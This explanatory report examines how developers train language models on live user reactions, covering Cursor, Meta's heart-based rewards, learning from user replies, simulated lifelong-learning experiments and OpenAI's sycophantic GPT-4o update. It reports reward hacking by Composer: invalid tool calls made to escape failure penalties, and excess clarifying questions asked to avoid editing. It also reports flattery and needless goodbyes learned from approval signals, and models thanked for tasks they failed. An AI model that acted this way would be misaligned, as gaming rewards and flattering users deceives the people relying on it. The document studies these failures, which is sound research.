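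Its successor, BlenderBot 3x, followed ten months later. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from BlenderBot 3's first three and a half months. It found that 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages received one. Both rates are far higher than in most products, perhaps because people had come to try out a research system. Some had also come to break it, and a safety classifier flagged more than one message in 20 in about 26% of conversations.

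Xu and colleagues then had three crowdworkers judge samples of the same messages. By majority vote, they rated 82.5% of the messages with no reaction as good, compared with 89.7% of those that users had liked, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down added more, but the crowdworkers still rated about 49% of the disliked messages as good, after weighting each type of complaint by how common it was. A developer that treated every disliked message as bad would have trained the model to avoid nearly as many good messages as bad ones. The crowdworkers also made mistakes, since they had not held the conversation and could miss what had annoyed the user.

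For this reason, the team trained a reward model on both the crowdworkers' labels and the users' reactions. They used it to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Evaluators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the users' reactions, because the crowdworkers' labels helped too.

### Cursor Tab

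Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Tab's model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions.

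Cursor's main concern was bad suggestions, which distract people. A developer can filter these out. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing suggestions that people would probably reject.

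Suppose the developer wants a suggestion to appear only if its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then:

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

If an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, the model should show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10%, the expected reward is −0.15, so it should show nothing. The rewards reflect a judgment about how annoying a bad suggestion is, since three rejections cancel out one acceptance. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the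 possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

Training uses a policy gradient method, which tries out different suggestions and makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. It estimates how to change the model's weights from this average:

direction of change = average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the suggestion)

The gradient is the change in the weights that would most increase the suggestion's probability. Training moves the weights in that direction if the reward is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The average has to cover suggestions in the proportions the current model makes them, so training needs on-policy data. Each update changes those proportions, so data collected before it are no longer on-policy.

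Old data can quickly lose their value when a model changes. Suppose the old model made suggestion A 99% of the time and suggestion B 1% of the time in some situation, while the new model makes each of them half the time. Only about 10 of 1,000 reactions to the old model would concern B. A developer could correct for this by giving each of those 10 a weight of 50 and each reaction to A a weight of about 0.5. But the 1,000 old reactions would then be worth only about 40 new ones, according to the effective-sample formula that survey researchers use.

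Cursor's solution is to release the updated model and collect new reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so users could encounter 12 or more versions of the model in a day. They would make 25 to 33 million requests per round if they worked at an even rate around the clock. Jackson and colleagues say most other providers instead train on fixed datasets or paid judgments and release a named model every few months.

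The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

The new model interrupted users less often. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 25% of them, or 250. The new model would make 790 and users would accept 32%, or about 253. Rejected suggestions would fall from 750 to about 537. That is a real benefit, and the one Cursor was aiming for, but the model did not give people noticeably more suggestions they wanted. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion also takes much less time than reading the code carefully, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how often users later deleted or repaired what they had accepted.

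### Cursor Composer

For larger jobs, a programmer describes a change to Composer, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In March 2026, Cursor said it was training this model on live use too. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says the main reason is that people are hard to simulate. A developer can imitate a programmer's computer well, but it is harder to imitate the programmer, who decides what to ask for and whether the result is good enough.

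Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's interactions with the current version of its model and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates all of the model's weights, runs automated tests and releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. The whole cycle takes about five hours. All or almost all of the data are on-policy, meaning they come from the same version that is being updated, but the rewards are still so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

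Cursor uses the live loop in addition to much more conventional training. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated programming sessions, with rewards for correct code and for qualities such as style and communication. It also describes CursorBench, one of the tests a new live version must pass. Its tasks come from real sessions by Cursor's own engineers and are more realistic than many public tests, with short, vague requests and a median of 181 changed lines. However, a model could suit those engineers and still get worse for customers who work differently.

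Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test with these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but they are hard to interpret because Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or any margin of error. It also doesn't say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. If an edit originally had an 80% chance of staying, the first result would mean either 81.8% or 82.3%. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward, which uses people's responses and the model's edits. If so, they would confirm that training raised its target, which is weaker evidence than a separate check of the code. The second measure also depends on interpreting what users write next, which has its own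 problems.

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The first involved tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

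This can happen even though a discarded example has no reward at all. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a task has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to one, so other actions become more likely, including broken calls, which carry no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

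The second case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often desirable, such as when a programmer's instruction is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower the reward but a question could not. Composer therefore asked more questions and edited less, and the reward had no point at which another question would score worse than an edit. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it has not published the new formula.

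In Tab, a reward of zero for doing nothing works well because users haven't asked for a suggestion. Composer's users have asked for a change, so an unnecessary question wastes their time, which the reward did not account for. One test in the technical report checks that Composer does not edit code when a user has only asked a question, but a model that edits too little would pass it easily.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't getting done. They note that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. When it doesn't, users' annoyance can fail to reach the training process, as it did with the clarifying questions. Cursor found that problem by watching how often the model edited code. The argument is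 closer to right about simulations, where no user is there to complain. Even there, monitoring can help. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that, in a simulated task to rebuild a deleted feature, the model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover file, which the company found with the help of its monitoring tools.

Longer tasks will change what Cursor can learn from its users. Most people now respond within an hour after Composer suggests an edit. If the model works alone for several hours, Cursor will get fewer responses, although each will concern a finished piece of work. Cursor will also find it harder to tell which of several hundred steps caused a bad result. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, it addressed a similar problem in training by inserting a short hint where the model made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after a call to one that didn't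 exist. It then trained the model to respond as if it had seen the hint, even when the hint was absent. Cursor writes these hints itself, so they do not replace users' reactions. In August 2026, it still told customers that real interactions helped it release an improved version several times a day.

### Hearts at Meta

People who chat with Meta AI can press and hold a response to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats these reactions as a way to learn from the chatbot's users, whose priorities may differ from those of trained raters following guidelines.

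The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. They examined whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of first-day responses with a heart went with 8% higher odds of returning. A similar rise in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a similar rise in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but it doesn't show that pleasing responses brought them back. People who already like chatbots will probably give more hearts and return more often.

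Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training dataset of a million responses. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict whether a response would receive a heart. This reward model, called P[Love], took as input the response and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation.

It differs from an ordinary reward model in that nobody compared two responses to the same prompt. A response either had a heart or didn't, so a useful answer that a busy person read and closed counted the same as a terrible one. In a separate test on Anthropic's public helpfulness data, Han and colleagues found that splitting the pairs into individually labelled responses reduced a reward model's accuracy by only about 3%. But those labels came from raters who had deliberately chosen between responses, so the test didn't reproduce the missing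 feedback on the 99.9% of messages that get no heart.

Given one response with a heart and one without, the P[Love] reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the response, since users saying a warm goodbye are more likely to give a heart whatever the chatbot replies. The model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom give hearts to a chatbot that has just refused them, and filtering the training data barely helped.

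Han and colleagues scored the answers of ten versions of Meta's chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With only ten versions, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong. Meta could therefore use the score to predict which versions users would probably like less and block them before anyone tried them.

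None of those ten versions had trained directly on P[Love], however. Once a model does, it can find responses that score well for reasons that have little to do with what people like. The researchers tested this by training three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best, and training made that response more likely. Separate reward models handled helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own prompts. The three versions differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts:

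| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
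| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta measured the change in hearts in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. At a starting rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would produce roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The published margins of error put the moderate version's gain between 0.7% and 18.7% and the aggressive version's between 18.7% and 37.4%. But Han and colleagues calculated these margins as if every prompt were independent. Meta had assigned whole users to a version, and one user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. After a correction, the aggressive version's gain would most likely still be distinguishable from zero, but the moderate version's might not be.

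Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 would mean that raters prefer a typical baseline response to the moderate version's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it weakens the paper's claim of up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", because the version with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness.

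Most of the visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version also started ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and it repeatedly said goodbye when one user typed gibberish.

People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. P[Love] learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the language model then produced more goodbyes. However, these can account for little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" continued to attract twice as many hearts, the extra goodbyes would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

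Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying different weights and preferring the moderate version. They suggest a stricter method, which would reward a response for its predicted hearts only if its helpfulness score was already high. Under a weighted mixture, a large enough gain in predicted hearts can make up for a worse answer. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, as long as the helpfulness reward model could detect an unnecessary goodbye.

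### Speed and what it leaves out

The systems differ in how quickly they learn, what they learn from and what stands between a new version and the public:

| System | Time for one cycle | Signal | Checks the developers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 models | About a week | Crowdworkers' choices between two replies | Comparisons by crowdworkers, with no public release |
| BlenderBot 3 | About ten months to the next version | Users' thumbs, plus crowdworkers' labels | Human ratings of quality and safety |
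| Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Whether users accept a suggestion | None described for each version |
| Cursor Composer | About five hours | Users' responses and what happens to edits | Automated tests before each release |
| Meta's heart experiment | One to two days of training | Hearts | Scores for hearts, helpfulness and safety, then an A/B test |

Meta's experiment covered one round of feedback. The researchers trained on hearts given to earlier models and measured the effect on users, but they did not train another version on the new hearts. A second round might have made the chatbot say goodbye even more often, since more goodbyes collect more hearts on goodbyes, or it might have corrected the habit if users had grown tired of it.

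Part of the difference in speed comes from the signals. Tab gets a reaction to almost every suggestion, while Meta gets one heart per thousand messages. If each company tested two versions with a million responses per version, and Tab's users accepted 25% of suggestions, Cursor could measure a relative difference in acceptance to within about 0.5%. Meta's margin for hearts was about 9%. A company relying on hearts would need far more traffic to learn anything useful in two hours.

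A short cycle keeps the data on-policy and lets a developer undo a mistake the same day. It also favours consequences that show up quickly. Cursor can learn within an hour that a programmer has deleted an edit, but a security flaw in an edit she kept may go unnoticed for months, by which time the company will have deployed hundreds of newer versions of the model. Waiting longer doesn't entirely solve this. Han and colleagues warn that slow outcomes, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are much harder to predict from individual responses.

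Checks before release could catch some of the problems that the quick signals miss. Automated tests fit into a five-hour cycle, but they only detect problems that somebody thought to test for. A/B tests can reveal unexpected problems, but they take time and expose people to the new version before anyone knows whether it is worse. OpenAI uses both kinds of check in its slower releases of ChatGPT and has still released a bad update.

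### Later disclosures

Few other developers seem to have published comparable details of a live feedback loop. The clearest later disclosure is about stored records of use. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor reports that the training data included trillions of tokens from its product, which capture how people work with code and software tools.

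A model can learn a great deal from such records about how programmers and AI systems work together, but other models produced the responses in them, so they are not on-policy data for Grok. Training on them also applies feedback outside the setting in which people gave it. Cursor promotes Grok 4.5 for finance and legal work as well as programming, and a programmer's reaction to a code edit is weak evidence of what a lawyer wants from a contract summary. SpaceX later bought Cursor, completing the purchase on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), so the same company now owns the editor that collects programmers' reactions and a general-purpose model that can learn from them.

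## Can users' replies be trusted as training data?

A reply such as "that's the wrong year, and it's too long" explains what was wrong with an answer, unlike a heart or a thumbs-down, and users write it unprompted. Cursor already counts dissatisfied follow-ups when it compares versions of Composer, and researchers have tried to train models on the content of these messages.

Users often give feedback in their replies. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations. Some of the conversations came from the LMArena site, where visitors were mostly testing models, and others came from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models in return for their conversation logs. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. People reworded a request,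 pointed out a mistake or asked for something the answer had left out.

### Why replies are hard to read

A user who rewords a request may be unhappy with the answer or may have changed her mind. A user who doesn't reply may have got what she needed or may have given up. "Thanks for trying" sounds positive but usually follows a failure. Users can also be pleased with a wrong answer, and some praise a model for giving a harmful one.

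Developers cannot pay people to read millions of conversations, so they need a model to find the feedback. GPT-4o-mini did this badly when Liu and colleagues tested it on their labelled conversations. Only about 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it missed about 64% of the feedback.

The researchers then tested whether using the complaints improved training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to replace those that had drawn complaints, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. They trained two older models with about 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. Including the complaint usually raised scores on MT-Bench, a test of 80 fairly simple questions, but always lowered them on WildBench, which uses longer and more detailed requests from real users. With WildChat's conversations, for example, Mistral's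 score rose from 5.77 to 6.32 on MT-Bench but fell from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench.

One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that a complaint often reveals something the user wanted but left out of the original request. A model trained on the new answers learns to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when a request already states everything the user wants.

### Rereading an answer in hindsight

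Rewriting an answer also changes things nobody complained about. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* by keeping the original answer and using the user's next message to work out which parts to encourage or discourage.

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, with the instruction to answer YES or NO, and the model writes "YES, water is wet." The user replies that she wanted YES or NO only. The researchers give the same model the question again, with her reply added as a hint. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes back over the old one and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known what she would say. Comparing this with the original probability gives a training signal for each token:

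signal = log(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

If the hint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 50% to 5%, the comma's signal is −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to continue after "YES". If the hint raises the probability of "YES" from 50% to 60%, its signal is 0.18, and training makes "YES" slightly more likely. The signal replaces the reward in a policy gradient method like the one Cursor uses for Tab. Over many conversations, the model moves towards what it would have said if it had seen each reply in advance.

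A thumbs-down would have penalised "YES" along with the rest. The method also needs no reward model and no label marking a reply as positive or negative. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a draft email, the hint barely changes the probabilities and the model learns almost nothing. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues sometimes found small positive signals after a change of subject, so moving on can count as mild approval. The signal also depends on how the model interprets the reply, so it will be wrong if the model mistakes a polite brush-off for approval.

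They tested the method on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies. One set came from WildFeedback, which keeps only the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. The other was a random sample. The scores of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, changed as follows:

| Test | Before | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
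| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the filtered conversations improved every score a little, but most of the gain disappeared with randomly chosen conversations. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the improvement there from 83.9 to 84.5 means the model passed about three more. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval from the filtered set but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the answers in those conversations, its AlpacaEval score halved, so the gain did not come from copying the answers.

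These results come from a single round of training on old logs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not the models being trained, had written the answers, so the experiment did not test a live feedback loop. In other experiments the team updated models continually, but with simulated users. After 200 exchanges with one who preferred short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 95% of the time. Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers.

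### Which corrections should apply to everyone?

Even when a model interprets a reply correctly, it can learn to apply it too broadly. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should not start giving vegan recipes to everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model sort real complaints and corrections by whether they would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would, and a person who checked a sample agreed with 86% of its decisions.

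*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds this distinction to the hindsight method by splitting each reply into parts and checking whether every good answer to the original request would have needed each part. A reply to an explanation might correct a fact, ask for a comparison with a kitchen and request an unrelated poem. Every good answer needed the right fact, so the correction should change the model's default behaviour. The kitchen comparison is a refinement that suits some people, and the request for a poem is not feedback on the explanation. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations this way, it classed 19.4% of the parts as corrections, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as containing nothing to learn from.

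Li and colleagues then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an unchanged model. One learns from the corrections by the hindsight method and writes a draft. The other learns from the refinements when to leave a draft alone and when to suggest a change. After training on real feedback, Ministral, a model with 14 billion parameters, improved from about 65.9 to 69.7 on IFEval and from 63.8 to 66.4 on AlpacaEval. The scores were about two points lower when both kinds of feedback were used to change the model's default behaviour instead. Without the examples of drafts to leave alone, the IFEval score fell to 57.6, well below where it had started, probably because the model kept adding refinements that broke the user's instructions.

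The approach did better with simulated users. On MemoryBench, a test of learning from feedback, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while hindsight training on whole replies reached only 49.6. But simulated users give better feedback than real users. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. It passed 97.0% of the simulated feedback and 50.4% of the real feedback. Experiments with simulated users may therefore make learning from replies look easier than it is.

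### Can a judge tell that a reply helped?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that users' feedback is too noisy to be useful. They argue that the models researchers use as judges often fail to detect the improvements that feedback produces. To test this, they took good answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert errors. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback.

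Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% of the errors on its own and 77.9% when the feedback explained the solution. In a smaller sample, even feedback that only indicated something was wrong raised its success rate from 49.2% to 59.5%. Feedback from real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 26% to 53% and that of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 70% to 89%.

The researchers took the cases where only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which answer was better. In the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 54% of the time when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and 34% when Gemini 3 Flash did. Answers written without feedback tended to change the style more, which the judge seemed to favour. The judge also made more mistakes on problems that a similar model could not fix unaided, perhaps because a model that can't detect an error also can't tell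 when it has been corrected.

This is a good reason to distrust some of the low scores that Liu and colleagues reported, since GPT-4 was the judge, but it casts equal doubt on good scores from such judges. The evidence is also weaker for real conversations than for inserted errors. Another model judged whether an answer had fixed the problem, and its judgments matched a person's closely on inserted errors (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real feedback (0.24). The models also revised answers only while the feedback was in their input, so the study did not test whether training on it would produce a lasting improvement.

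### Learning from what people keep

People's actions can be easier to interpret than their written replies. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the code-completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy on the code programmers ended up with. When the model receives a request, the system records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has edited that text or moved to another file, the system treats whatever is now between the two sides as the correct answer to the original request, whether the programmer accepted the model's suggestion, edited it or typed something else. Another model then shortens the code to a piece a person could check in seconds, and filters remove faulty examples and passwords.

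Tencent reports that the share of suggestions its own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Part of this increase could come from the model offering fewer suggestions when it was unsure, because its training included cases where the correct output was no suggestion. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withholding suggestions cannot explain the whole improvement.

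A final version can still be misleading because, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, it may be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround the programmer intends to replace. The method also depends on people finishing the work themselves, and someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot about a rash doesn't leave a corrected version.

### What happens after many updates?

In a live feedback loop, small errors can build up from one update to the next. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, found that models kept improving over successive rounds of two text games, but the games reported the result of every move. Users' reactions are less reliable. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested the effects of having a model learn from such reactions night after night.

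Kongsilp used versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night, the model trained on the chosen attempts and on recent earlier ones. Kongsilp calls each run of this loop a life, and ran 127 of them, some lasting a simulated year. Most took place in WebShop, an imitation online shop, where a score out of 100 measured how well the model handled 50 test requests.

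When the judge knew the true outcome, the smaller model's score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed near that level. This result is an upper bound, since a deployed system would rarely have such a judge. When the model judged its own attempts with the help of the user's words, its score reached about 52 on day 6, had returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Three other adapter designs did not prevent the decline.

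Kongsilp therefore gave the job to a separate model that never changed. It received the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt. An early version did reasonably well with users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so that they sometimes gave up politely or moved on without comment, and tried a version trained on a wider range of reactions. In three of its five lives, scores fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one of these, the model being trained had failed to buy a pair of loafers, and the user wrote, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. The separate model gave this reply its top score, so the failed attempt became a training example.

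A stricter reader first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. If it wasn't, the model learned nothing from that attempt. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader counted as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. However, the share of plain acceptances it counted as success also fell, from 70% to 59%.

On day 14, four of the stricter reader's five lives scored between 53 and 60, close to the upper bound of 63. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night. The other four fell to 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, while the lives that learned from true outcomes stayed at about 62. By day 60, the stricter reader did no better than letting the model judge itself.

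Bad lessons don't readily explain this decline, because only 2% to 10% of the lessons in those 60-day lives were failures. A shortage of lessons may not be the cause either. The survivors learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the upper bound, but lives with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks in an earlier experiment. Giving a model two correct lessons a day would test whether the shortage matters, but Kongsilp has not yet done so.

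A larger reader might still mistake polite dissatisfaction for approval. Kongsilp used Qwen3-32B to write and label example reactions for training the stricter reader, and Qwen3-32B labelled about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions as approval.

Across 97 WebShop lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score. This partly reflects the lives judged by true outcomes, which had no failures among their lessons and all did well. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. Kongsilp points out that the relationship is also partly circular. A collapsed model makes mostly failed attempts, so the judge has little else to choose from, and poor performance can cause bad lessons as well as result from them.

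The first night gives better evidence because every life started from about the same level. Of the 20 lives that relied on a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never learned anything. A reader accepted at most six attempts on the first night, so one failure could make up much of the model's training.

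The damage may have been quick because the skill was simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something 99% of the time, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to complete a purchase, which a collapsed model had stopped doing. A subtler skill might be learned or lost differently.

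### When users cannot see the outcome

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether they had got the right product, but real customers often don't. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot to cancel a flight may be told that it has been cancelled, but can't see the airline's database to check.

Kongsilp tested this with τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. The stricter reader correctly interpreted the customers' thanks as sincere. But in 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons, the model had failed the task. In one, the customer asked the model to cancel all upcoming flights and thanked it warmly at the end, although the model had not completed the task.

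A user's thanks can even be a sign that the model failed. In a trial before any training, the reader accepted 6% of the successful airline conversations and 30% of the failed ones. If a model succeeds at 25 airline tasks out of 100, the reader would accept one or two of the successes and 22 or 23 of the failures, so about 94% of the training examples would be failures. These rates come from a small number of conversations, but a plausible explanation is that the right response in some airline tasks is to refuse what the customer wants, and people seldom thank anyone for a refusal.

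After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. When it learned only from true successes, its rate still fell from 23% to 13%. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. About three-quarters of the true successes it learned from came from airline tasks. The model got better at these but worse at retail tasks and at telecom tasks, which it had never practised. The smaller model declined less when it learned from customers' reactions than when it learned from true outcomes.

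*Learning through Discernment* is a preprint by one author, whose company funded the work. All the users were simulated, and most comparisons had only three to five lives on each side. Larger models may judge their own work better. On WebShop, the model could retry an attempt that a judge had rejected, except when the judge knew the true outcome, so the comparison between judges did not test their judgments alone. Kongsilp built the stricter reader after seeing polite give-ups ruin the earlier lives, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers reply. The WebShop results therefore show that the reader can avoid a known mistake, but they are weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

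The problem of the unseen outcome does not depend on these details, because a customer's thanks can't convey something the customer didn't know. Kongsilp recommends learning from a reaction only when the user could check the result, and otherwise combining reactions with outcomes that the developer can verify. Some of these outcomes, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking, show up only later.

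## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its users' approval?

Users can approve of a bad answer because they don't know it is wrong, as when a customer thanks a chatbot for a cancellation that never happened. They can also approve of a bad answer that they have read in full, because it flatters them or takes their side. Training a model on that approval will produce more answers like it. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

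### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them in a single model, and trained that model by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. In the April update, the thumbs reward, the memory changes and the fresher data had each looked beneficial on its own.

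Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on thumbs gives them 0.2 and 0.7. If thumbs have a share w of the total weight, the frank answer's lead is:

lead = 0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.5 × w

If one change gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a quarter of the weight, the frank answer stays ahead by 0.175. A second change of the same size puts it behind by 0.05, so training favours flattery, which neither change would have caused alone. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

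OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The new model did well on automated tests with fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

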